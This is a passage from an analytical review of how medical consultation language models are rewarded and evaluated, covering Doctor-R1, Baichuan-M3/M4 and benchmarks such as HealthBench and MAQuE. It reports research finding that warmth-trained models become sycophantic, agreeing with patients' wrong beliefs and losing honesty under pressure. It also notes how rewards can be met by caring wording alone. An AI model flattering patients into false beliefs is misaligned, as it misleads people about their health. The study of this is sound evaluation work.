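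A passive patient also never tires of questions. M3's consultations roughly doubled in length after reinforcement learning, and the reward discourages repeated questions much more clearly than long consultations. A real person with chest pain might give up well before the twentieth turn. Stiff phrasing is the only fault the team names for SPAR that directly concerns the doctor's manner, and it carries the mild penalty.

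### True claims that come too soon

The fact verifier would accept the advice to take aspirin daily, because guidelines support it for people with angina. Baichuan counts correct knowledge applied in the wrong context as a hallucination. But even a claim that included all the information the model had about the woman would leave out her ulcer, because none of the model's questions covered it.

Other parts of M3's reward can help when the model fails to ask about past bleeding. If the rubric for questioning includes past bleeding, the model loses reward for not asking. The check on each exchange covers safety risks, so it could penalise the aspirin advice. If the missing question lowers the verifier's score enough, the case never reaches the diagnosis stage. All three depend on a rubric or judge identifying the missing fact, a weakness M2 and Doctor-R1 share.

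*Baichuan-M4* extends SPAR to reward key passages of the consultation in which the model takes a sufficient history, recognizes risks in time and uses tools appropriately. Training starts with first visits and then adds follow-ups, in which the model also has to use records and summaries from earlier visits. M3 handled only single episodes of illness, and only in text.

The strictest rule applies to skin disease, where the model gets no reward for a diagnosis unless it has gathered a complete chain of evidence. The team doesn't describe a similar rule for medicines, such as one that would withhold the reward for recommending aspirin unless the model had asked about bleeding.

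When M4 searches the literature, its reward also depends on how well the results match the patient group, treatment, comparison and outcome in question. This could lead it to studies of aspirin in people with recent ulcers, if it has found out that the woman had one. The team warns that the evidence M4 cites may still not apply to the patient, and that its advice on medicines can overlook contraindications. The team wants a licensed clinician to review all such advice.

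Baichuan has published much less about M4's reward than about M3's. The M4 report contains no reward formulas, thresholds or ablations, and it doesn't say whether Baichuan still uses M3's penalty for false claims.

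## What changes when a reward is added or removed

To find out what a reward does, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. Baichuan did this for M3's fact penalty, and Lai and colleagues did it for several parts of Doctor-R1's reward. Doctor-R1's replies became both kinder and more accurate. But when researchers at Oxford trained models for warmth alone, they made more mistakes, including medical ones.

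### Doctor-R1 with and without the process reward

The table gives MAQuE scores out of 100. One middle column shows the scores without the process reward, and the other shows them without the store of high-scoring past turns used to give the model hints.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B before training | No process reward | No stored turns | Doctor-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 49 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
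| Empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 93.8 |
| Clarity | 66.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Relevance of questions | 74.1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 87.5 |

The full training raised empathy by 50.6 points and accuracy by 11. Without the process reward, which scores each turn, empathy rose by 20 points and accuracy by 3, so most of each gain seems to depend on that reward.

The evidence that the process reward helps is much stronger for empathy than for accuracy. Lai and colleagues report every MAQuE accuracy score as a whole percentage, so they presumably used 100 cases. If so, the model got eight more diagnoses right with the process reward than without it, which could be chance. Removing the reward probably also weakened the store, which ranks past turns partly by their rewards, so worse hints may explain some of the loss.

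Clarity barely moved in any version. Doctor-R1's reward combines empathy and clarity in one score, so a model can raise it by sounding kinder without explaining anything more plainly. For example, it might score well for empathy by telling the woman with the burning chest how frightening this must be, even if it then said "angina" without explaining the word.

Training raised the average HealthBench score from 25.1 to 36.3. Without the process reward, training raised it to 32.6, so the process reward accounts for about a third of the gain. On HealthBench's hardest cases, the score rose from 12.1 to 18.7 with the process reward and to 17.4 without it, so the process reward accounts for only a fifth of the gain.

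Removing the process reward lowered Doctor-R1's score for communication from 47.2 to 39.1, but its score for seeking missing context fell only from 26.4 to 25.2. The reward seems to have improved the model's communication more than its ability to detect missing information, which is surprising because the judge scores information gathering at every turn.

Comparing Doctor-R1 with Qwen3-8B also mixes two kinds of training, since the team fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning. The team repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and reported HealthBench scores after each stage:

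| Measure | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 13.73 | 16.83 | 20.76 |
| Accuracy | 18.64 | 22.24 | 24.35 |
| Communication quality | 38.02 | 44.01 | 54.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised communication quality by 10.4 points and accuracy by only 2.1, although the reward gives medical accuracy twice the weight of empathy and clarity. Training on a reward can probably improve a small model's communication style more easily than its medical knowledge.

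Xu and colleagues saw a similar split with PulseMind, whose reward counts how often a reply beats those of rival models. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate in consultations from 65.2% to 76.0%, but its results on medical exam questions hardly improved. They suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model what it could learn from such questions. A simpler explanation is that the reinforcement learning did not reward exam answers.

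### Removing empathy, humility or the veto

Lai and colleagues also trained one version without the empathy and humility scores, and another without the veto on unsafe or inaccurate replies. They tested these versions on 500 HealthBench cases. In the table, a safety violation is a reply with a negative safety score, and the number of replies is in brackets.

| Version | Emergency referrals | Safety violations | Communication | Empathy (1 to 5) |
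| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor-R1 | 54.44 | 0.8% (4) | 47.16 | 4.39 |
| No empathy or humility score | 54.31 | 1.0% (5) | 39.40 | 3.88 |
| No veto | 52.72 | 1.8% (9) | 46.86 | 4.19 |
| No process reward | 52.21 | 1.8% (9) | 39.05 | 3.82 |

Removing the empathy and humility scores worsened communication almost as much as removing the whole process reward. Taken at face value, this means the other six scores contributed almost nothing to communication. The team removed both scores at once, so either could be responsible for the drop. For example, a model that stops admitting uncertainty may communicate worse even if it remains equally empathetic.

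The version without the empathy and humility scores handled emergency referrals about as well as Doctor-R1 and had one more safety violation, so there is no sign that rewarding empathy made the model less safe. But the comparison leaves out diagnostic accuracy. Doctor-R1 diagnosed 60% of the MAQuE cases correctly, and without the same figure for the other version, it is unclear whether the empathy and humility scores raised or lowered accuracy.

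The team reports that removing the veto raised safety violations by 125%, a difference of five replies out of 500. If the veto had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The team's own evaluator, which comes from the same model family as Doctor-R1, also decided what counted as a violation. The veto trains the model to avoid negative safety scores from that evaluator, so the training optimised almost directly for fewer violations. The score for emergency referrals is more independent because it uses HealthBench's rubrics. It was 1.7 points lower without the veto, which also suggests that the veto helps, but the difference is small.

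### Identical rows in Doctor-R1's results

Some of Doctor-R1's published ablation results are identical when they should differ. The version trained with PPO has the same HealthBench scores as a version that retrieves stored turns by similarity alone, in all 13 columns and to two decimal places. The version with only fine-tuning also has the same scores as the version trained with 10,000 simulated patients.

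Two separately trained models would almost never agree that closely. Lai and colleagues may have listed one training run under two names, or put a row in the wrong table. An earlier version of the paper reported nearly the same scores for retrieval by similarity but did not include the comparison with PPO, so the PPO row is more likely to be the wrong one. The current version still has both pairs of identical rows, and until the team explains them, Doctor-R1's advantage of 36.3 to 33.2 over PPO is not good evidence that GRPO works better.

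The problem may extend to the reward ablations. The communication score without empathy and humility is 39.40, the same as in the duplicated row. The communication score without the veto is 46.86, which is the context awareness score in that row. Either match could be a coincidence. The emergency score without the process reward is 52.21 in one place and 51.21 in another.

None of this affects the MAQuE results. In the ablation, the model's empathy rating was 4.39 with the empathy and humility scores in the reward and 3.88 without them, which also supports the conclusion that these scores made the model kinder. How much they affected communication is less certain.

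### Training models only to be warmer

The main evidence for a trade-off comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even if it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from an 8B Llama model to GPT-4o, without reinforcement learning.

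The team had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. The rewrites used caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Human raters found the models' replies warmer after two training passes through this data.

The team then tested the original and warm models on 500 medical questions from MedQA, which have known answers. They reworded the questions as a user might ask them, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

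Warmth training raised the error rate on the medical questions by 8.6 percentage points. The increases were 8.4 points on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The next table shows how the gap between warm and original models, averaged over the four tests, depended on what the user added to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
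| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects particular models and conditions instead of these averages.

A worried patient may well express both a belief and an emotion. The woman with the burning chest could write that she has been feeling low and thinks the burning is only reflux. A model that has learnt to validate her feelings may validate her diagnosis too. In a summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

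Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics, except that the 8B model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge questions. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

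The most important check trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Fine-tuning alone therefore didn't explain the errors that warm training caused in these three models. Telling the models to be warm, without training them, also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

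The wording "can reduce accuracy" in the *Nature* title is more cautious than the title of the first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The change is sensible because the team tested only fine-tuning and instructions, and doesn't claim that every way of making models warm has the same effect.

### Whether warmth caused the medical errors

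Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) that this experiment lacked a control, because the replies were also rewritten for the cold version and no model was trained on the originals. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three 8B models on the original replies and on warm rewrites.

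The table shows accuracy in percent on the multiple-choice MedQA and on Medical-o1, which comes from HuatuoGPT-o1's data and requires a written answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 |
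| DeepSeek-R1 8B, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

Training on the original replies caused nearly all of the drop in scores, and training on the warm rewrites lowered them by at most two more points. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between everyday chat and the tests. Qwen3-8B, Doctor-R1's starting model, lost 12 points on Medical-o1 when trained on the original replies.

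This conflicts with the Oxford team's finding that cold training did little harm, but the two controls differ. Shi and colleagues used only 8B models, while the Oxford team ran its cold control only on larger ones. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. The Oxford team's cold replies were rewritten by GPT-4o and may be better than the original ChatGPT replies. Small models may also be easier to damage, as the 8B model's loss on knowledge questions suggests.

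The format of the questions could also matter. The warm Oxford models mostly kept their multiple-choice scores but did worse in free text, so Shi and colleagues' version of MedQA might miss the effect. Question format can't be the whole explanation, because Medical-o1 requires written answers and the warm rewrites lowered scores only slightly there too.

For small medical models, careless fine-tuning of any kind looks like a bigger threat to accuracy than warmth. The Oxford result is still the better evidence for larger models and for users who volunteer a wrong belief, which Shi and colleagues' medical questions don't include.

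### Rewarding warmth together with accuracy

Doctor-R1's judge scores accuracy and safety along with tone, whereas the Oxford experiment trained models to imitate warm replies with no penalty for becoming less accurate. This difference could explain the opposite results.

Suppose the woman says she thinks it's only reflux. One sampled reply kindly agrees, and another gently tells her that pain on the stairs could come from her heart. The veto applies to the first reply, however kind it is, but only if the judge detects the inaccuracy. When it does, training favours the second reply, so the model learns to correct her kindly.

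Doctor-R1's 11-point gain in accuracy doesn't prove that rewarding empathy did no harm to accuracy. The model was also rewarded for accurate statements and correct diagnoses. Those rewards could, for example, have raised accuracy by 14 points while the empathy reward lowered it by 3.

The total reward can't show such an exchange either. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), an experiment on training models for diagnosis, ordinary GRPO and the full method ended with almost the same reward (0.318 and 0.317), but the model trained with the full method diagnosed more cases correctly.

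Shi and colleagues come closest to testing an empathy reward by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages. A judge scored whether the model had understood the user's feelings, expressed itself warmly and met the user's unspoken need. The reward was based mainly on the harmonic mean of these three scores, so one low score reduced it sharply. A smaller term covered qualities such as logic and accuracy, but the judge had no reference answer to check facts against.

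| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| MedQA, % correct | 61 | 63 |
| Medical-o1, % correct | 36 | 35 |
| Trivia, % correct | 35 | 29 |
| Honesty under pressure, % | 26 | 20 |
| Resisting the user's opinion, % | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Empathy rose and the medical scores stayed about the same, but the model got worse at recalling facts and at staying honest when a prompt pushed it to say something false. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the drop in honesty is about eight answers. Shi and colleagues trained one model once and call the experiment preliminary. The results are somewhat reassuring about medical knowledge, but the lower honesty score is a concern when patients push for a particular answer.

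The experiments with instructions show more directly why a model's other goals matter. Untrained models received one of several system prompts. One prompt asked for accurate, concise answers, another for warmth throughout, and a third for accuracy first and warmth second.

| Model | Instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | MedQA, % | Medical-o1, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accurate and concise | 3.47 | 55.0 | 43.4 |
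| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm everywhere | 4.67 | 42.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy first | 3.78 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accurate and concise | 3.67 | 75.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Warm everywhere | 4.34 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy first | 3.79 | 76.6 | 61.4 |

Asking Llama for warmth everywhere halved its score on Medical-o1. Putting accuracy first raised both medical scores and still made the replies somewhat more empathetic, though the gain was only about a quarter of that from asking for warmth everywhere. GPT-4o-mini was much less sensitive, so the trade-off may be smaller for a stronger model.

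The content of the training examples also matters. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B models on 4,803 examples that included medical questions and had warm replies throughout. This did less damage than fine-tuning on the chat data. Llama's score on Medical-o1 rose from 43% to 47%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 49% to 43%.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together as a possible remedy, and Shi and colleagues list this as future work. Doctor-R1 is trained with such a reward. A proper test would be to train three versions of the same consultation model, one with only the accuracy terms, one with only the empathy terms and one with both, then compare their diagnoses for patients who are calm, distressed or convinced of a wrong explanation.

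That test should include distress, which can lower medical accuracy even in models without warmth training. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, and accuracy on Medical-o1 fell in five of the six models and versions they tested. The Llama model without warmth training dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Doctor-R1 trains with simulated patients who express emotion, which might make it more robust, but Lai and colleagues' ablations don't compare calm patients with distressed ones.

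## What scores from simulated patients and automatic judges show

Most comparisons between consultation models rely on three benchmarks. HealthBench grades one reply per conversation, while MAQuE and ScanBench grade a whole consultation in which the model questions a simulated patient. All three have scores with names like "communication" or "clarity", but these scores measure different things, and none comes from a real patient.

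### HealthBench grades one reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Baichuan-M2*, 262 doctors wrote its 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language-model pipeline generated them from material that doctors had listed.

The tested model reads the conversation so far and writes the next reply. GPT-4.1 then checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The conversation ends there, so the model never receives an answer. If it asks the woman with the burning chest whether the burning comes on with effort, it can earn points for the question, but HealthBench can't show whether it would recognise angina if she said yes. *AutoMedic* (2025) criticises such benchmarks because their fixed conversation histories leave the model in a passive role.

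HealthBench reports scores by theme and by axis, and both breakdowns include a communication score. A theme is a kind of conversation, such as emergency referrals, and its score covers every criterion applied to those conversations, including the medical ones. An axis is a kind of criterion, such as accuracy, scored across all conversations. In tests by Lai and colleagues, Doctor-R1 scored 47.2 on the communication theme and 64.2 on the communication quality axis. The communication scores in their reward ablations are theme scores, so they partly reflect medical content.

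Communication quality is closer to patient experience than context awareness is, but it still measures whether a reply meets criteria that doctors wrote. It also seems to have gained little from Baichuan's newer training. *Baichuan-M3* reports that context awareness rose from 48.0 for M2 to 56.2 for M3, while the two models' scores for communication quality differ by only 0.4 points.

### MAQuE grades the questions

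Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, presented MAQuE, which tests how well a model questions patients. Three members of the team also worked on Doctor-R1. The 2,824 cases come from licensing exams, a question bank, medical journals and a set of synthetic patients. A test runs as follows:

1. The team splits each case into short facts, about 24 on average. One dermatology case includes "lips always feel dry" and "has tried vaseline".
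2. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient. It picks up to three facts that answer the latest question and puts them into one or two sentences, in a style and mood assigned to that patient.
3. The tested model asks one question at a time, for at most ten rounds. It can see a list of possible diagnoses, but its instructions forbid it to give a diagnosis or any advice.
4. GPT-5 reads the conversation and makes the diagnosis.
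5. GPT-4o-mini grades the conversation, including the clarity and empathy of the questions.

GPT-5 makes the diagnosis for every model, which separates skill at asking questions from skill at diagnosing. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when given only the opening complaint and in 85.2% when given the full file, so the tested model's questions determine where accuracy falls between those figures. Accuracy rose to only 46.4% with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B's questions, compared with 58.4% with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. This result is roughly what one would expect, because HuatuoGPT-o1's reward gave it no reason to ask questions.

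MAQuE defines patient experience as clarity and empathy. Clear questions use plain words and leave no doubt about what the doctor wants to know, while empathetic ones are respectful, gentle and concerned. Because the model isn't allowed to give a diagnosis, MAQuE doesn't test whether it would explain angina well or break bad news kindly. A separate score, adherence, penalises any advice, including telling a patient to go to hospital at once.

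Lai and colleagues tested eleven models on MAQuE, apparently with 100 cases. The table shows seven of these models. The last column is the share of the facts in the case file that the model obtained.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Empathy | Clarity | Facts found, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 47.8 | 71.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 46.0 |
| Doctor-R1 | 60 | 93.8 | 69.8 | 38.5 |
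| Grok-4 | 58 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 31.3 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 57 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| DoctorAgent-RL | 50 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 35.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 40 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 21.4 |

Diagnostic accuracy and rated empathy are almost uncorrelated across all eleven models (0.02). GPT-5 had the best accuracy and nearly the worst empathy. Grok-4 was almost as empathetic as Doctor-R1 and much clearer, although nothing suggests that xAI trained it to question patients.

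The differences in accuracy are mostly too small to rank the models. Doctor-R1 leads M2 by three cases, and GPT-5 leads Doctor-R1 by seven. HuatuoGPT-o1's deficit is large enough to take seriously, and it also appeared in the original MAQuE test.

### Two sets of MAQuE scores

Gong and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both tested GPT-5, Baichuan-M2 and Qwen3-8B, the model from which Doctor-R1 started. Some of the results agree closely and others don't:

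| Model and measure | Gong and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, accuracy | 68.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5, empathy | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Baichuan-M2, accuracy | 57.8 | 57 |
| Baichuan-M2, empathy | 43.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 65.0 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, empathy | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The accuracy of Qwen3-8B matters most, because Doctor-R1's 11-point gain from training is measured from Qwen3-8B's score of 49%. If Qwen3-8B reaches 65%, Doctor-R1 is no more accurate than the model it started from, and may be less accurate. The 16-point difference between the two Qwen3-8B scores is too large to plausibly come from chance in which 100 cases the team drew.

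The two teams probably ran the test differently. After one turn in Lai and colleagues' experiment, M2, GPT-4.1 and Doctor-R1 all scored below the 40.4% that GPT-5 reached in the original test without asking any questions. Lai and colleagues may have used harder cases or let a weaker model make the diagnosis, but they say they used the official script, so the cause isn't clear. Until somebody tests Doctor-R1 and Qwen3-8B side by side under the original conditions, Doctor-R1's gain in empathy is much better established than its gain in accuracy. The two teams nearly agree on Qwen3-8B's empathy score, and Doctor-R1's is about twice as high.

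### How the simulated patient changes the score

Gong and colleagues also made their simulated patients more realistic in steps and measured how GPT-4o-mini coped. In this experiment, GPT-4o-mini asked the questions and made the diagnosis. Each row adds one feature to the patient in the row above:

| Simulated patient | Accuracy, % | Facts found, % | Clarity | Empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
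| Basic | 57.6 | 51.3 | 75.4 | 41.5 |
| Reveals at most three facts per answer | 56.8 | 43.8 | 74.6 | 41.4 |
| Speaks vaguely or colloquially | 52.0 | 39.7 | 77.1 | 43.4 |
| Forgets details and shows emotion | 51.4 | 39.5 | 76.7 | 71.7 |

Accuracy fell by about six points, and most of the drop came when the patients stopped describing their symptoms clearly. Tests with articulate simulated patients therefore probably overstate how well a model would do with real patients.

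The change in empathy is more surprising. With the same model and the same instructions, the score rose from 43.4 to 71.7 once the patients forgot things and showed emotion. This 28-point rise is more than half the gap between GPT-5 and Doctor-R1. Gong and colleagues suggest that unclear or emotional answers lead the model to attend to the patient's feelings. This makes sense, since "I'm scared it's my heart" leaves more room for a sympathetic reply than "it started on Monday". But the rise also means that empathy scores depend heavily on the simulated patient, so scores from tests with different patients aren't comparable.

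Even the most realistic of these simulated patients differs from a real patient in ways that affect the result. When the case file doesn't contain the answer to a question, the simulated patient must say it isn't sure. For example, the model might ask the woman whether she has ever had a bleeding ulcer when her file doesn't mention one. A real woman would almost certainly know, and her "no" would make aspirin safer to recommend. The simulated one says she isn't sure, and the model gets no credit for finding a fact. MAQuE therefore rewards safety questions only if the case writer recorded the answer.

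The opposite problem is that a simulated patient may know facts that a real patient would not. Many of the cases started as exam questions, and the instructions allow the model to ask about examination findings and laboratory results. The simulated patient can report its test results if they are in the file, while most people who see a doctor about a burning chest have no results to report.

MAQuE simulates how the doctor's manner affects the patient. After each question, GPT-4o-mini predicts the intensity of the patient's emotion on a scale from 1 to 5. It is instructed that confrontational questions may raise negative emotions and reassuring ones may lower them. The patient experience score does not include this prediction. Instead, the judge grades the wording of the questions in a separate call, so a model that used caring phrases but left the patient frightened could get full marks for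 empathy. The predicted emotion is only another model's guess, but it is closer to what "patient experience" ordinarily means.

### ScanBench checks a list of facts

Baichuan built ScanBench to test the steps of a clinic visit. Its 303 cases come from 12 hospital departments, more than a third of them from general practice. *Baichuan-M3* describes three stations:

- **Questioning:** the model interviews a simulated patient, and GPT-4.1 checks which of the listed facts it has covered.
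- **Tests:** the model proposes possible diagnoses and chooses from 38 types of test. Missing an essential test costs more than missing an optional one.
- **Diagnosis:** the score depends on how closely the final diagnosis matches the reference in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis, and came first at all three stations. The questioning score has four parts. For comparison, Baichuan also tested hospital doctors with at least five years' experience:

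| Part of the questioning score | M3 | GPT-5.2-High | M2 | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising danger signs | 75.8 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Clarifying the symptoms | 84.5 | 81.4 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| Asking about related symptoms and causes | 72.6 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Following standard procedure | 59.9 | 43.2 | 35.3 | 37.2 |

Baichuan calls the second part "Clarity Matters", but it is about how precisely the model establishes the symptoms, while clarity in MAQuE is about whether the patient can understand the questions. ScanBench has no score for empathy or any other part of patient experience.

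M3 scored over 20 points higher than the doctors for questioning as a whole, but this is weak evidence that it questions patients better. M3's training used similar stages and checklists, and the doctors had no such preparation. A doctor who has already recognised angina may also see no reason to ask about family history before calling an ambulance, and on a checklist this looks the same as forgetting to ask.

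Obtaining more facts doesn't reliably lead to better diagnoses either. In Gong and colleagues' main test, GPT-5 made the diagnosis whether it or M2 had asked the questions. It was right in 68.4% of cases after its own questions and 57.8% after M2's, even though M2 uncovered more of the facts (33.8% compared with 30.2%). GPT-5 probably chose more useful questions, though it may instead make better use of answers to its own.

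A checklist can also make a consultation worse for the patient. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to cover the standard topics, such as symptoms, medical history and examination results, before ending the consultation, it asked slightly more questions and found fewer facts. Its empathy score fell from 71.7 to 40.8, its clarity score from 76.7 to 61.0, and its accuracy by about three points. M3 learned its checklist through training, so it may handle one better than a model following instructions. ScanBench can't show whether it does, because it doesn't measure what the questioning is like for the patient.

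### Whether Doctor-R1 is better than Baichuan-M2

Lai and colleagues conclude that their 8B model outperforms M2, which is four times its size. The table brings together their own measurements of the two models:

| Test | Baichuan-M2 | Doctor-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, 500 English cases | 33.2 | 36.3 |
| HealthBench, communication quality | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, 300 English cases | 23.7 | 18.7 |
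| MAQuE, accuracy | 57 | 60 |
| MAQuE, empathy | 65.2 | 93.8 |
| MAQuE, clarity | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| MedQA, 200 questions | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| Rating by two doctors (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.30 |

Doctor-R1 is clearly ahead on rated empathy, and M2 is ahead on the hard HealthBench cases. The two models differ by three cases on MAQuE accuracy and four questions on MedQA. Only the main HealthBench result therefore gives substantial support to the claim that Doctor-R1 is better overall, and something is wrong with M2's row in the table that reports it.

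HealthBench assigns each conversation to one of seven themes. If theme $t$ has $n_t$ of the $n$ conversations and an average score of $\bar s_t$, the overall average is

$$\bar s = \sum_{t=1}^{7} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\bar s_t,$$

which can't be higher than the best theme score. M2's average is 33.16, but its best theme score is 28.24. Grok-4's row has the same fault, with an average of 33.03 and a best theme score of 24.25. Either the averages or the theme scores must be wrong.

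The theme scores look less believable. M2's reported scores are higher on the hard set than on the main set for five of the seven themes. Its score for emergency referrals is 20.2 on the main set and 21.8 on the hard set, while GPT-5's falls from 63.2 to 27.0. *Baichuan-M2* reports 74.6 for the same theme on the full benchmark. Lai and colleagues highlight Doctor-R1's 25-point lead over M2 in communication, which comes from the theme scores. On the communication quality axis, they report a lead of 6 points.

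M2's average may be too low as well. Baichuan reports 60.1 for M2 on the full benchmark, while Lai and colleagues report 33.2. Lai and colleagues used only English cases, which could explain some of the gap. But the results on hard cases suggest that their whole set-up produces lower scores. They measured 23.7 for M2, compared with Baichuan's 34.7, and 29.6 for a chat version of GPT-5, compared with the 46.2 Baichuan lists for GPT-5. Nobody has published a test of Doctor-R1 under Baichuan's conditions. On present evidence, Doctor-R1's replies sound kinder than M2's and M2 does better on difficult cases, but the published scores don't establish which model is better overall.

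### How well automatic judges agree with doctors

The doctors' ratings in the last row of the table come from a check on Doctor-R1's Qwen3-8B judge. Lai and colleagues had that judge, GPT-4.1 and two doctors score 40 cases. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.52 between the Qwen judge and GPT-4.1 but about 0.24 between the Qwen judge and the doctors. Agreement between two language models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

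The doctors gave M2 4.31 and Doctor-R1 4.30, effectively a tie, although Lai and colleagues write that all three sets of scores put Doctor-R1 first among the open models. The doctors rated both above GPT-5, which got 4.05. On medical accuracy, they scored M2 higher than Doctor-R1 (4.50 to 4.00), while the Qwen judge scored Doctor-R1 higher (3.67 to 3.43). The samples are tiny, though. The automatic judges' averages are all multiples of one-seventh for M2 and one-ninth for Doctor-R1, so each average seems to come from fewer than ten replies.

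Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether a reply meets a specific criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two groups of doctors, 135 in all, decided whether replies from 11 models met the same 82,500 criteria. The team measured agreement with macro-F1, which HealthBench also uses. It averages the F1 scores for criteria marked as met and those marked as not met. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

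| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| One group of doctors with the other | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 with the doctors | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B with the doctors | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on doctors' decisions, with the doctors | 0.83 |

On this task, automatic judges agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The trained judge's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because it learned from decisions about other models' replies, apparently to the same cases.

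The third row is the most relevant to the rewards. Qwen3-8B, without special training, was as good as a second group of doctors at checking specific criteria. Doctor-R1 uses the same model as its judge but has it score broad qualities, and the judge's rankings hardly matched the doctors'. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and there were only 40 cases. Still, the results favour Baichuan's approach with M2, in which the judge answers a series of narrow questions, though they don't show that the criteria are the right ones.

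A judge can also agree well with doctors and still be stricter or more lenient overall. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of doctors marked 51.0% and 54.3%. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with their trained judge, one of the three highest-scoring models fell out of the top three. Small differences between models on a benchmark like this may therefore depend on which judge the developer picked.

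The best evidence on patient experience comes from Gong and colleagues. Seven people without medical training compared pairs of consultations drawn from 208 conversations by four models. Their judgments correlated with GPT-4o-mini's scores at 0.99 for empathy and 0.66 for clarity. People rarely agree as closely as 0.99 on single conversations, so the team probably calculated the correlations from the four models' averages. In that case, 0.99 is good evidence that the judge ranks these models' empathy as lay readers would, but with only four models, 0.66 could easily be chance. The readers were judging somebody else's consultation, without being ill or worried themselves.

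Despite these problems, there is a good case for automatic judges. Scoring all 11 models on all of ClinConsensus takes 825,000 decisions, ten times as many as either group of doctors contributed to the comparison, and a developer may want to repeat such a test every week during training. A fixed version of a judge also applies the same instructions to every model, and other researchers can rerun it, whereas a panel of doctors is expensive to reassemble and its members may have changed their minds. This makes judges useful for finding large differences and checking whether a change in training had any effect, but a difference of one or two points between two companies' models needs better evidence.

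### General models and newer benchmarks

Baichuan reports that M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench and GPT-5.2-High scored 63.3. On the hard cases, M3 scored 44.4 and GPT-5.2-High scored 42.0. *Baichuan-M3* presents M3's performance as the best so far, but the company's earlier M2 report listed the older GPT-5 at 46.2 on the hard cases.

ClinConsensus is a useful second opinion, because it comes from Alibaba, which makes neither of the two leading models. Zheng and colleagues count only what a reply achieves beyond a minimum. If it meets $s$ of the 30 criteria, its score is

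$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21},$$

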